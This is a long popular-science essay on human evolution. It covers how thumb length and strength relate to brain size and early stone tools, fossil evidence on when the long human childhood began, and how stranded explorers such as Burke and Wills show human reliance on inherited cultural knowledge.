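The thumb also has to press hard. The paleoanthropologist John Hawks, in Nautilus' *Are Humans the Greatest Things Created by the Human Hand?* (2013), writes that no other ape's thumb has its own flexor pollicis longus, a forearm muscle that bends the tip of the thumb to clamp it onto an object. Our broad fingertips spread the pressure, and our mobile little finger curls inwards to cup a stone in the palm. A saddle-shaped joint at the base of the thumb lets it turn to face the other fingers, according to *Anatomical variations of the deep head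 of Cruveilhier*. Humans and Neanderthals also have a small spur on the palm bone of the middle finger, which steadies the hand under heavy loads.

The brain controls the hand, so it is hard to tell whether clumsiness comes from the hand or the brain. A bonobo called Kanzi learned to chip stone flakes, but only after long training. Hawks attributes the difficulty to Kanzi's hands, because the bonobo seemed to fully understand what a flake was for and how to cut with it. But making a flake also requires controlling the blow, so Kanzi's brain may have been part of the problem.

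### Thumbs and brains in 95 primates

Muscles rarely fossilise, but finger bones sometimes do, so biologists can compare thumb length in living and extinct species. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*, used thumb length to test whether hands and brains evolved together in 95 living and fossil primates. They measured the palm bones of the thumb and index finger, which are a good guide to the full length of each digit.

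Large animals have long thumbs simply because they are large, so the team looked at how long each thumb was for its hand. Their main model was:

log(thumb) = a + b × log(finger) + c × log(brain)

Here b measures how thumb length changes with finger length, and c measures how it changes with brain size among species with equally long fingers. The estimate of c was about 0.12. If two species have equally long fingers and one has a brain twice as large, its thumb should be 2^0.12 times as long, or about 9 per cent longer. A threefold difference in brain size, roughly the difference between chimpanzees and people, corresponds to a thumb about 14 per cent longer.

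The model also accounted for how closely the species are related. Nobody knows the exact primate family tree, so the team ran each version of the model on 100 plausible trees. The table gives the range of typical estimates across those trees.

| What the model included | Species | Slope for finger length | Slope for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger length only | 95 | 0.87 to 0.89 | Not included |
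| Finger length and brain size | 95 | 0.69 to 0.72 | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| The same, without hominins | 89 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.08 to 0.11 |
| Finger length and two brain regions | 49 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.16 to 0.20 for the neocortex, none detected for the cerebellum |

The link between thumbs and brains held in all 100 trees, with or without hominins, so it isn't something peculiar to our own lineage.

Baker and colleagues then used the pattern in other primates to predict each hominin's thumb length. When they used only finger length, five of the six hominins had much longer thumbs than predicted. When they added brain size, only *Australopithecus sediba*, a small-brained hominin that lived in South Africa about 2 million years ago, still stood out. Our thumbs are unusually long for a primate, but not for one with such a large brain. However, the test is lenient because it counted a hominin as an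 exception only if its actual thumb length was very unlikely under the model. It shows that our thumb length is compatible with our brain size, but not that brain size fully explains it.

The neocortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, and parts of it plan movements and combine sight with touch. The cerebellum also helps control movement, so the team had expected both to be linked to thumb length, but they found a link only for the neocortex. The two regions tend to grow together, which makes their effects hard to separate, but the cerebellum showed no link even when tested alone. The neocortex also does much besides controlling hands, so its link with thumb length doesn't prove that hand control enlarged it.

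Biologists have seen 28 of the living species in the sample use tools, but those species did not have longer thumbs than the others either. Their thumb length and brain size were also related in the same way. The results were the same when the team counted only species that make their tools, and when they left out species seen using tools only in captivity.

### What thumb length leaves out

Thumb length is one indicator of dexterity. In 41 primate species, Baker and colleagues found that longer thumbs went with a larger "manipulation workspace", an estimate of how far the thumb and index finger can move a small object between them. But thumb length doesn't measure strength. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* notes that people with stronger precision grips use stone flakes more efficiently, while the ratio of thumb to index finger has no significant effect.

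*Biomechanics of the human thumb and the evolution of dexterity* (Karakostis, Haeufle and colleagues, 2021) estimated thumb strength in fossils using computer models of the opponens pollicis, a muscle that pulls the thumb towards the fingers. The models calculated the turning force the muscle could produce at the base of the thumb. Since the muscle does not survive, the researchers ran the models once with human muscle strength and once with chimpanzee muscle strength.

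When modelled with human muscles, *Australopithecus* thumbs scored between those of chimpanzees and people. With chimpanzee muscles, they scored close to chimpanzees. Even *Australopithecus sediba* fit this pattern, although its long thumb would otherwise suggest great skill. Two thumb bones from Swartkrans in South Africa, about 2 million years old, scored much higher. So did *Homo naledi*, a small-brained species that lived only about 335,000 to 236,000 years ago.

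The model covers one muscle and one joint, and most of the early species are represented by a single hand. Nobody knows whether the Swartkrans bones belonged to early *Homo* or to *Paranthropus*, a related group of hominins with huge teeth. Even so, the results suggest that hominins had long thumbs well before they had strong ones.

Gorillas also show that a good thumb is not enough for regular tool use. They have longer and sturdier thumbs than chimpanzees but rarely use tools in the wild, according to *Sticks and Stones*.

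### How little the proportions of the human hand changed

Biologists once commonly assumed that the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had chimpanzee-like hands, with long fingers and a short thumb. If so, toolmaking might have reshaped the hand completely. *The evolution of human and ape hand proportions* (Almécija, Smaers and Jungers, 2015) came to a different conclusion.

Researchers compared the lengths of the thumb and ring finger in 270 living monkeys, apes and people, and in several fossils. Every person had a longer thumb relative to the hand than any other living ape, but people overlapped with capuchin monkeys and geladas (grass-eating monkeys from Ethiopia). Human hand proportions are therefore unusual only in comparison with other apes.

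The team then measured each bone against body size and compared several possible histories of how the proportions evolved. In the history that fitted best, chimpanzees and orangutans evolved long fingers separately, probably for hanging from branches, while the hands of gorillas and hominins changed much less. Chimpanzees' thumbs look short mostly because their fingers are long.

Almécija and colleagues concluded that human finger and thumb lengths have changed only slightly since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. They think the change probably came when hominins began walking upright regularly, and almost certainly before hominins regularly made stone tools. Nobody has found fossils of the common ancestor, so its hand is an estimate, but the result stayed much the same when the team changed the estimated body weight for a key fossil or left that fossil out.

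Baker and colleagues measured thumbs relative to fingers, so a species could stand out in their test because its thumb grew or because its fingers shortened. If Almécija and colleagues are right, much of the difference between people and chimpanzees comes from the chimpanzee's fingers. The human thumb would then need much less explaining, whether by toolmaking or brain growth.

### Hands, tools and brains in order

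The table puts the main fossils and tools in order. Early *Australopithecus* and *Ardipithecus* had brains roughly the size of a chimpanzee's.

| Years ago | Hands | Tools | Brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 million | *Ardipithecus* has a shorter thumb than later hominins, like a gorilla's or gibbon's | No stone tools known | Ape-sized |
| 3.85 to 2.95 million | *Australopithecus afarensis* has proportions much like ours | Oldest reported stone tools, 3.3 million years old | Ape-sized |
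| 2.9 to 2.6 million | Few hand fossils | Oldest Oldowan tools | Still small in most hominins |
| 2.2 to 1.8 million | First thumbs with strong opposition, at Swartkrans | Oldowan tools common, and first hand-axes towards the end | Growing in *Homo* |
| 1.5 million | *Paranthropus boisei* has human-like proportions | Hand-axes, Oldowan tools and bone tools | Small in *Paranthropus*, larger in *Homo* |
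| 1.4 million | *Homo erectus* has the spur that steadies the middle finger | Hand-axes | Frontal lobes changing in *Homo* |

The 3.3-million-year-old tools come from Lomekwi in Kenya, and archaeologists disagree about them. The evidence is much firmer for the Oldowan, a simple technology of striking sharp flakes off a stone. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) describes Oldowan tools from Namorotukunan, also in Kenya, in three layers dating from 2.75, 2.58 and 2.44 million years ago. The toolmakers chose particular kinds of rock, and their methods changed little over those 300,000 years, even as the surroundings became drier and more variable.

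The oldest known tools are probably not the first. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses the spacing of known sites to estimate that hominins began flaking stone about 3.9 million years ago, though this includes the disputed Lomekwi tools. Earlier hominins may also have cut things with naturally sharp stones, which archaeologists would struggle to recognise as tools.

Archaeologists also usually cannot tell which species made a tool. For more than half a century they knew *Paranthropus boisei* almost entirely from its skulls and teeth, and generally credited tools found near it to *Homo*. Between 2019 and 2021, a team in Kenya dug up a partial skeleton whose teeth left no doubt that its hand bones belonged to *P. boisei*. The paleoanthropologist Carrie Mongle and colleagues described it in *Nature* in October 2025.

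The hand had human-like proportions and a grip as powerful as a gorilla's, but lacked the specialised wrist of later humans and Neanderthals. Accounts differ on how skilled it was. *Extinct Human Relative Capable of Making and Using Tools, Study Shows* (Kelly, 2025), an article from a co-author's university, reports that *P. boisei* could handle stone tools as well as early *Homo*. According to Science News' *Fossil hand bones point to tool use outside the Homo lineage*, the researchers thought it could pinch objects, but less deftly than early *Homo*.

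According to Smithsonian magazine's *Discovery of First Fossil Hand Linked to P. Boisei*, the paleoanthropologist David Strait, who was not involved in the research, told National Geographic that the hand was arguably the best evidence yet that *Paranthropus* made tools. The hand shows what the species could have done, but doesn't prove that it made tools. Archaeologists have also found *Paranthropus* teeth at a 2.9-million-year-old Oldowan site, but other hominins could have made the tools there. Mongle, quoted by IFLScience, said nobody can be sure which hominin made a tool "without the hominin dying with the stone tool in its hand".

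Wear on fossil hand bones may not show whether dexterity came before large brains. According to *Peak pressure experienced by the human hand during suspension and vertical climbing*, climbing loads parts of the hand in much the same way as making Oldowan tools, so either activity could have caused changes in bone shape. Hurwitz, Almeida‐Warren and colleagues (2026) note in *Impacted Bones* that researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about the skills of *Australopithecus* from similar evidence.

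### Sharp flakes made by accident

The first sharp flakes may not have needed skilled hands. Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Flake production*, studied wild yellow-breasted capuchins that crack nuts at Fazenda Matos in Brazil. A capuchin stands upright, lifts a stone to head height in both hands and slams it down. The blows are poorly controlled and often break the stone. Of the 357 pieces the team collected from the nut-cracking sites, 333 were flakes and other fragments broken off the stones. Complete flakes averaged about 4 by 2.5 centimetres.

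Long-tailed macaques in Thailand make similar debris when they crack nuts. In a statistical comparison, the stones they struck fell within the range of Oldowan sites. But the stones struck by both kinds of monkey differed from the Oldowan ones when the comparison included only tools more than 2 million years old. The monkeys' flakes vary more in size than Oldowan flakes and are more likely to keep the outer surface of the original stone. The monkeys mostly broke flakes off one face of a stone, while hominins more often worked several faces.

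Proffitt and colleagues suggest that hominins may have discovered flaking through accidents like these. If so, sharp-edged pieces were already lying around before some hominins began to pick them up and use them. Hurwitz and colleagues report that no one has seen a wild nonhuman primate make a sharp-edged tool and then use it.

Chimpanzees also knock off flakes when they miss a nut, and they ignore the flakes. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* gives the common explanation that chimpanzees' teeth are already sharp enough for whatever they need to cut. So toolmaking may have been held back more by the lack of a reason to cut things, perhaps large carcasses, than by an inability to make an edge. It could also have been held back by a failure to see that a broken stone would be useful, and we can't tell from the flakes which it was.

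### Whether hands drove the growth of the brain

Baker and colleagues argue that hominin brains grew so quickly partly because skilful hands take brain tissue to control. Their argument is supported by the link between longer thumbs and larger brains across primates, and by the fact that long thumbs and stone tools appeared before most of the growth in hominin brains.

But the same link would appear if larger brains had made longer thumbs more useful, or if some way of feeding, such as pulling food out of shells and stems, had favoured both. Long thumbs also did not reliably lead to large brains. *Australopithecus afarensis* had human-like proportions for hundreds of thousands of years with an ape-sized brain. *P. boisei* had them more than a million years later, and its brain was still small. Capuchins and geladas also have long thumbs, but their brains are far smaller than any great ape's.

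Stronger thumbs appeared about 2 million years ago, which better matches the time when the brains of *Homo* were growing. *Homo naledi* had a strong thumb, but its brain was still small after its relatives had evolved large ones. A capable hand therefore doesn't need a very large brain to control it, and doesn't inevitably lead to one.

Hands could also have helped brains grow by improving diet. The anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that richer food let hominins manage with a smaller gut, which freed energy for a larger brain. Sharp tools would have made meat and marrow easier to get, and the gut seems to have shrunk about 2 million years ago. But Oldowan tools are at least 600,000 years older than that, so tools alone did not bring the change quickly. Hominins may also have needed to use them much more regularly before their guts shrank.

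Later changes are harder to put in order. The spur on the middle finger may have made hand-axes possible, or generations of using hand-axes may have favoured hominins with the spur. The oldest known spur is about 300,000 years younger than the oldest hand-axes, but hand bones from *Homo erectus* are so rare that older spurs could easily be missing from the fossil record.

### Whether hands were already good enough

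If hominins had capable hands all along, something other than dexterity must have limited their technology. How well this claim holds depends on the technology.

The hand was only partly ready for making the first stone flakes. Its proportions were in place early, but the strength of the thumb came later, and the bonobo Kanzi's difficulties suggest that flaking is hard with an ape-like hand. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* suggests that even Oldowan flaking may not have been possible until earlier tool use had favoured stronger thumbs. A technique from about 500,000 years ago, in which toolmakers prepared the edge of a stone before striking it, requires a more forceful grip than any earlier technique and may have needed a hand much like ours. Hands could therefore have held back toolmaking more than once during the Stone Age.

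Dexterous hands came long before farming and metalworking. In the model by Karakostis and colleagues, a member of our species who lived between 130,000 and 92,000 years ago had thumb strength within the range of recent people, as did several Neanderthals. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so for at least 80,000 years some people had thumbs as strong as ours but neither farmed nor worked metal. Their brains were also about as large as ours, so brain size can't explain the delay any better than hands can.

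## Human childhood: whether long care came before large brains

Humans have an unusually long childhood and an unusually large brain for an ape, and the two probably affected each other's evolution. Adults feed a child for years after weaning, while it learns from them. Long care may have allowed large brains to evolve, or large brains may have made long care necessary. Fossil teeth, which record how fast a child grew, offer some evidence about which came first.

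### Human and chimpanzee lives compared

In *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (2000), Kaplan, Hill and colleagues compared wild chimpanzees with four groups of people who lived almost entirely on wild foods: the Aché of Paraguay, the Hadza of Tanzania, the Hiwi of Venezuela and the !Kung of southern Africa.

| | Hunter-gatherers | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Age at weaning | About 2.5 years | About 5 years |
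| Mother's age at first birth | 19.7 years | 14.3 years |
| Time between births if the first child survives | 41 months | 67 months |
| Chance of surviving to 15 | 60 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Average age at death of those who reach 15 | 54 years | 30 years |
| Age at which the young find as much food as they eat | Mid to late teens | Soon after weaning |

The gap in survival may be too wide, because the chimpanzee figures include deaths from epidemics such as Ebola and polio.

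Human mothers wean their children earlier than chimpanzees do, so our long care consists mostly of feeding weaned children. A woman who has a baby every 41 months, each needing food from others for 17 years, would have five children to feed at once if all of them survived. A chimpanzee mother usually has one to feed. Hagen (2026), in *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*, reports that women of child-bearing age in these societies gathered roughly as much food as they ate. Other people had to provide the rest. In the three societies with food records by age, Kaplan and colleagues found that men produced most of the surplus and that women past child-bearing added some, especially among the Hadza.

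More recent work suggests that children do more to feed themselves. Researchers who followed Hadza children on foraging trips, instead of weighing only what they brought back to camp, found that the children often gathered more calories in a day than an adult needs. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy, 2022) cites a six-year-old who reportedly collected 7,000 kilocalories of figs in one day. Figs are not always ripe, but the age at which children can feed themselves clearly depends on what grows nearby.

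### Why a long childhood might have evolved

Kaplan and colleagues see childhood as an investment in skill. People eat foods that are rich but hard to get, such as large animals and buried tubers. Learners produce little food for years, but as adults they produce enough to feed the next generation as well. Only those who live long enough to use their skills benefit from the investment, so a shift to these foods would have favoured a long childhood, a long life and a large brain together.

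The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues argue that a long childhood is a by-product of a long life. Fertility falls to almost nothing at about 45 in both women and female chimpanzees, but few wild chimpanzees live that long, while many women live for decades afterwards. On their account, a woman who feeds her grandchildren allows her daughter to have another baby sooner, so genes for a longer life spread. Childhood lengthened too, because mammals that live longer as adults tend to mature later, and children learn during it because they have the time.

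In both accounts, food passes from old to young. Hagen simulated families in which a woman had her first baby at 20, then one every three or four years until she was 30, 38, 50 or 60. Families ran short of food when the parents were middle-aged. They could avoid the shortage if older children foraged, mothers stopped having babies in midlife, and older couples passed on their surplus. The simulation tracks how much food people share but not who gives it to whom, so it can't show whether grandmothers mattered more than fathers. Hagen also cites data from the Tsimane, who farm and forage in Bolivia, showing that grandfathers gave grandchildren more calories than grandmothers did.

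Sarah Hrdy emphasizes the number of carers more than who they were. A baby with several possible carers benefits from being good at reading them and winning their attention. She argues that this made hominins unusually good at understanding one another before their brains grew large.

In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) argues that childhood gives people time to explore. Someone who must find food today does best to look where they found it yesterday, but if they always do that, they won't discover anything better. A child fed by others can try things that fail without going hungry. Gopnik cites experiments in which young children considered a wider range of possibilities than adults.

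A long childhood does not make an animal curious. *The elaboration of exploratory play* points out that wild primates, even long-lived and slow-maturing orangutans, explore far less than people and are much warier of new things. Experiments with modern children cannot show that childhood became longer because exploring was useful.

### How helpless babies could favour clever parents

Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, suggest that looking after babies could itself have made hominins more intelligent, through a feedback with four steps:

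1. A baby with a large head is likely to die during birth unless it is born early.
2. A baby born early is more helpless and needs care for longer.
3. Cleverer parents are better at keeping a helpless baby alive, so natural selection favours intelligence.
4. Cleverer parents tend to have larger brains, which their children inherit. Those children have larger heads and must be born earlier still.

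The argument works whether the limit on a newborn's head comes from the mother's pelvis, which cannot widen much in an animal that walks upright, or from the energy she can supply during pregnancy.

Piantadosi and Kidd turned the steps into three formulas. If an adult's head has a radius of R centimetres, a child's head x months after conception has a radius of:

g = R × e^(−37.1 × e^(−0.42x))

The chance of surviving birth is 1 / (1 + e^(g − 5.48)), where g is the radius of the newborn's head in centimetres and 5.48 is typical for humans. The chance of then surviving childhood is e^(−0.4M/I), where I is the parents' intelligence and M is the number of months from birth until the head reaches 99 per cent of its adult size. Doubling the parents' intelligence halves the rate at which children die.

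The table shows the results of these formulas for a species with adult heads the size of ours and for one with heads half as wide. The calculations use Piantadosi and Kidd's assumption that the parents' intelligence equals their head radius.

| Adult head radius | Birth after conception | Survive birth | Survive childhood | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 cm | 9 months | 98 per cent | 37 per cent | 36 per cent |
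| 4.2 cm | 15 months | 83 per cent | 65 per cent | 54 per cent |
| 8.4 cm | 9 months | 87 per cent | 60 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 8.4 cm | 15 months | 9 per cent | 80 per cent | 7 per cent |

A small-headed species does better with late births, and a large-headed one with early births. Early births also turn a large head from a serious handicap into an advantage. A species that already has fairly large brains and early births therefore tends to evolve even larger brains and earlier births.

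Piantadosi and Kidd then simulated populations of 1,000 over 100 generations. Only those that started with large enough brains and early enough births went on to the runaway growth. Piantadosi and Kidd acknowledge that something else, perhaps a change in diet or habitat, must have brought hominins to that starting point. The model's timing is also unrealistic. A simulated child's head is nearly full size within 20 months of conception, whereas Le Cabec, Colard and colleagues (2021), in *Insights into the palaeobiology of an early Homo infant*, say that a human brain takes until about age six to come that close to full size.

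To test the idea, Piantadosi and Kidd compared 23 groups of closely related primate species, using age at weaning as a measure of how helpless the young are. Primates that wean later scored higher on tests of intelligence, even after accounting for brain or body size. The comparison left out humans, who would not have fit the pattern because hunter-gatherers wean at half the age chimpanzees do. Weaning age is therefore a doubtful measure of helplessness in the one species the theory is meant to explain. Intelligence may also be the cause of late weaning, since the young of clever primates have more to learn.

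The feedback works only in animals that give birth to live young, because a bird's head can keep growing after its mother lays the egg. Piantadosi and Kidd think this explains why human-level intelligence evolved in a mammal. But dolphins also bear live young and have large brains, and their newborns can swim straight away, so large brains can evolve without helpless babies.

Owen Lovejoy, the anthropologist who edited the paper for its journal, says in Scientific American's *Does a Newborn's Helplessness Hold the Key to Human Smarts?* that humans are so unusual that some kind of runaway selection must have occurred. Even if he is right, it could have been a different kind, such as the runaway growth of culture in the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues.

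### Whether foraging takes decades to learn

If childhood evolved for learning to forage, people should take a long time to become good at it. *The life history of human foraging* (Koster, McElreath and colleagues, 2020) tested this with about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 hunters at 40 places. The average hunter reached peak skill at 33, but already had 89 per cent of that skill at 18 and kept at least that level until after 56. The average age at peak ranged from about 24 in two societies, one in Peru and one in Papua New Guinea, to 45 among the Valley Bisa of Zambia.

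These figures suggest that hunters do most of their learning before adulthood, which fits a long childhood better than decades of adult training. But Pretelli and colleagues note that only 7 per cent of the records came from people under 20, so the estimates are weakest for the ages that matter most here. The Aché supplied more than 14,000 of the records, and none of the societies lived by hunting alone.

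Skill can rise with age simply because children grow bigger and stronger. The anthropologists Nicholas Blurton Jones and Frank Marlowe tried to separate the effects of practice from those of growth by paying Hadza people to take part in tests. Men and women dug tubers equally efficiently, although they differ greatly in how much they practise. Children who had spent years at boarding school did as well at digging and archery as children who had never left the bush. Among people willing to make the dangerous climb up baobab trees, older climbers were no better than younger ones.

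Blurton Jones and Marlowe found no effect of practice on any of these skills, but they acknowledged that a few lost years of practice might harm some skill they had not tested. Tracking animals is an obvious candidate, because working out where an animal has gone takes more than strength or good aim.

Pretelli and colleagues compared how well young people obtain different kinds of food, using records of 714 children and adolescents from 28 societies. On average, a child of five gathered about 20 per cent as much as a 20-year-old, and a child of ten about half. Young people matched adults at collecting fruit, fish and shellfish by adolescence, but were still improving at digging tubers and hunting as they reached adulthood. As the investment account predicts, the foods that take the most skill were the slowest to master.

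However, the comparison combines strength and knowledge into one measure called skill, so it can't show that children were slow because they had a lot to learn. A later study, *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania*, measured knowledge separately and found that foragers who knew more about the local plants and animals did not bring back more food. Overall, there is good evidence that hard foods take years to master, but weak evidence that learning is the reason.

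### Teeth from a child who lived 1.77 million years ago

Neither kind of evidence from living people can show when childhood became longer. Teeth add a microscopic layer every day as they form, and these layers survive after death. *Dental evidence for extended growth in early Homo from Dmanisi* (2024), a study led by Christoph Zollikofer of the University of Zurich, examines the layers in the teeth of a young member of early *Homo* found at Dmanisi, in Georgia.

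The team scanned the teeth with intense X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, to see the growth lines without cutting the fossil. They counted the lines and reconstructed how each tooth had grown from birth. The youth had died at 11.4 years old, give or take 0.6. For about the first five years, the back teeth lagged behind the front ones, as they do in people, but then grew quickly and caught up.

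Science News' *Fossil teeth hint at a surprisingly early start to humans’ long childhoods* reports that a youth from Dmanisi would have had a full set of mature teeth by age 12 to 13.5. Chimpanzees reach that point at 11 to 13, and people at 18 to 22. The Dmanisi hominins had brains only slightly larger than those of chimpanzees.

Zollikofer's team concluded that early *Homo* evolved a longer period of growth before its brain became much larger. ESRF's *The secrets of fossil teeth revealed by the synchrotron* (2024), from the laboratory that made the scans, argues that children who used their milk teeth for longer probably depended on adults for longer. It adds that another skull from Dmanisi belonged to an old individual who had lived for years without teeth, so others had presumably helped with food. On this argument, groups with old members could pass on more knowledge, which would have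 favoured a longer childhood and then a larger brain to hold that knowledge.

Debbie Guatelli-Steinberg of Ohio State University, who reviewed the study for the journal, also thought the order of events was the main result. In Smithsonian magazine's *These Fossil Teeth From an 11-Year-Old Reveal Clues*, she says the slowdown appears "before a major increase in brain size".

Other specialists doubt that the youth had a long childhood. The paleoanthropologist Tanya Smith told Science News that the youth's first molar came through at about three and a half, much closer to the chimpanzee age than the human one. In modern people this molar comes through at about six, when the brain reaches its adult size, and Le Cabec and colleagues treat its appearance as the end of childhood. By that definition, any childhood at Dmanisi must have been short.

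Kevin Kuykendall, of the University of Sheffield, accepts the unusual pattern but suggests that the available foods or the age at weaning could have caused it. Chewing tough food early, for example, might favour earlier back teeth, and softer food might remove that pressure. Neither explanation requires grandmothers or shared care.

The journal's *Peer Review File* (2024) shows how much the argument depends on comparisons with other apes. One referee pointed out that orangutans' teeth mature later than the Dmanisi youth's, yet orangutans pass on no more knowledge between generations than other largely solitary mammals. Some features the team called human-like also occur in baboons and some chimpanzees.

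In response, the team added gorillas, orangutans, bonobos and more fossils, and compared the maturity of all the teeth at once. In this comparison, people differed clearly from every great ape. The Dmanisi youth followed the human pattern at a faster pace, as did the *Homo* skeleton from Nariokotome, in Kenya. The pattern is therefore hard to dismiss as ordinary ape variation, but the team still only inferred from it that adults fed the children for longer. They now describe their account of how childhood evolved as a hypothesis.

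### Older and younger fossils

The delay may be much older than *Homo*. The Taung child, a young *Australopithecus* from South Africa, lived between 2.96 and 3.03 million years ago, according to Macho, Neubauer and colleagues (2026) in *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers*. They found that its second molar was forming late compared with its first, much as in modern children. This could mark the beginnings of childhood or a longer period of growing up after the young could feed themselves, or both.

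If the Taung child's teeth show the beginnings of childhood, then childhood began more than a million years before the Dmanisi youth lived, in a hominin with a brain of about 400 millilitres, within the range of living chimpanzees. Macho and colleagues warn that their sample is small and that nobody will ever know for certain whether the Taung child still depended on adults.

They also found the delay in every specimen they studied of *Paranthropus robustus*, whose relatives kept small brains until they died out. So either late back teeth do not show that adults were feeding the young, or longer care did not lead to large brains in that branch. Kuykendall's dietary explanation also looks more plausible if the same delay appears in hominins with such different teeth and ways of feeding.

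Later fossils suggest that growth slowed to a human pace only recently, and not in every species. Bower's *Human evolution put brakes on tooth growth* describes work by Christopher Dean and colleagues, who report that *Homo erectus* teeth grew at an ape-like speed and that slow growth had emerged by about 100,000 years ago. Hawks's *New insights into the biology of Homo luzonensis* reports that researchers judged that the teeth of *Homo luzonensis*, a later species from the Philippines, developed in much the same order and at the same pace as a chimpanzee's.

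### Cause, cost or separate condition

Long parental care in humans probably arose in stages, and large brains probably caused some of them. Very slow growth seems to be a trait of large-brained hominins. Hunter-gatherer children gain only about 2.1 kilograms a year between the ages of five and ten, against 2.5 for chimpanzees, even though the children are heavier to begin with. A body that grows slowly needs less food while the brain is still using a lot of energy, so this part of childhood looks like a consequence of having a large brain.

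If the Dmanisi team is right, the needs of a large brain are less likely to explain how long childhood began, because a brain barely larger than a chimpanzee's should not have needed extra years of care. Shared feeding could have come first for other reasons, such as a richer diet or shorter gaps between births. It would then have allowed larger brains, as parental feeding seems to have done in birds and other mammals. But something still had to make intelligence useful, whether hard-to-get food, knowledge worth copying or, as Piantadosi and Kidd propose, the demands of caring for helpless babies.

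Long care may matter to technology less because it raises intelligence than because it gives the young time to learn what others know. Someone must feed a child who spends years learning a craft. But the Aché, Hadza, Hiwi and !Kung had the full human pattern of a long childhood and care from fathers and grandparents, and they lived almost entirely on wild foods. Long care may be necessary for farming and metalworking, but it is clearly not enough to produce them.

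## Stranded explorers: individual reasoning and inherited knowledge

Children in foraging societies spend years learning what older people know. Adults who arrive somewhere without that knowledge are presumably as intelligent as the locals, so how they fare gives a rough idea of how much the knowledge matters. Many European explorers were in this position. In 1861 the Australian explorers Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills starved beside a creek where other people were finding enough to eat.

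### Hunger at Cooper Creek

Burke, Wills, John King and Charley Gray travelled with camels from a depot at Cooper Creek, in the desert interior, to the north coast. Gray died on the return journey. The others reached the depot on 21 April 1861, but the party waiting for them had just left, leaving about 100 kilograms of buried food. They tried to reach Mount Hopeless, 240 kilometres away, but failed. By the middle of June they were living entirely on nardoo, a fern. The local Yandruwandha people pounded its hard spore cases into flour. Burke and Wills were dead by early July. King survived because the Yandruwandha fed him until a search party arrived.

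Henrich and McElreath, in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, use the story to show how heavily people depend on learning from others. In their account, nardoo is toxic unless it is processed properly. The Yandruwandha knew how to process it, but the explorers did not, despite their training and equipment.

In *More like a picnic party* (2017), Phoenix studied the expedition's records, walked its route and concluded that nardoo did not poison the men. Other researchers had blamed thiaminase, an enzyme in nardoo that destroys vitamin B1 and can cause the disease beriberi. Bergin argued in 1982 that the Yandruwandha made nardoo safe by baking it, while the explorers drank it as raw porridge. The biochemists Earl and McCleary argued in 1994 that the Yandruwandha made it safe by grinding it with water, while the explorers baked it. The two explanations contradict each other, and the Yandruwandha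 served Wills both cakes and porridge.

Hunger alone may be a sufficient explanation. Wills recorded that each man ate 600 to 750 grams of nardoo a day. A chemist who analysed a small sample in 1985 found 128 kilocalories per 100 grams, so the men were getting about 770 to 960 kilocalories a day from it. The chemist estimated that each man needed about 2.2 kilograms a day, roughly three times what they ate.

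Even if nardoo was harmless, the explorers lacked knowledge the Yandruwandha had. After their hosts gave them nardoo bread, Wills went looking for a tree that bore the seed, and the men took about ten days to discover how it grew. They found gathering it slow, probably because they picked up the spore cases one by one, whereas Yandruwandha women swept them up with brooms. They also had no grinding stone at first and never worked out how to catch the creek's fish for themselves.

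Dick, a Paakantyi man who guided another part of the expedition, used his local knowledge to feed two of its messengers when they ran out of food. He gave them snakes, rats, mussels, crayfish and small birds. He then left them with people who could look after them and walked 300 kilometres in eight days to get help, living on two small goannas.

The explorers lacked knowledge, but Burke also drove away people who could have helped them. When some Yandruwandha came to the camp with fish, he knocked the nets out of their hands and told King to fire. The Yandruwandha ran off, and Burke never saw them again. Wills had got on well with the Yandruwandha and wanted to live near them, but they had moved on by the time the three men tried to join them. King later treated a Yandruwandha woman's infected arm, and she supplied him with fish and nardoo. He therefore survived by joining people who had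 the knowledge, without having to master it himself.

### The cultural niche

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) call such disasters the "lost European explorer experiment". Their main example is Sir John Franklin, who set out in 1845 to find the North West Passage with two ships and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in Arctic Canada, and everyone eventually died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead poisoning. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for almost a thousand years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he survived.

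Hunting a seal in winter shows how much there was to learn, since a hunter who gets most of the steps right may still go hungry. The hunter finds a breathing hole in the snow-covered sea ice, opens it and smells it to check whether a seal still uses it. The hunter then probes the space below with a curved piece of antler to learn its shape and decide where to aim. Next, the hunter covers most of the hole again and ties a bit of down over the gap, where it will move when the seal comes. After a wait that can last hours, the hunter strikes with a harpoon whose head detaches but stays tied to a strong line.

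Boyd and colleagues argue that people also rely on practices they do not understand. In Fiji, taboos stop pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating sea creatures that often contain toxins. The women share these taboos but give quite different reasons for them. If natural selection favours people who accept such customs without a good explanation, those people can benefit from knowledge that no one has worked out.

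This view has to explain why copying would help a population at all, since the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that it doesn't help just because it takes little effort. Suppose that knowing the right way to get food is worth 10 units and working it out uses up 3, leaving 7. Copying uses up none, but the copied method may be out of date and worth nothing.

1. When copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who have just worked out the right method. They get almost 10 units, so copying spreads.
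2. As copying spreads, more people copy other copiers, and their information gets older.
3. Copying stops spreading when a copied method is right only 70 per cent of the time, because copiers then also get 7 on average.
4. Everyone now gets 7 units, exactly as much as if nobody copied.

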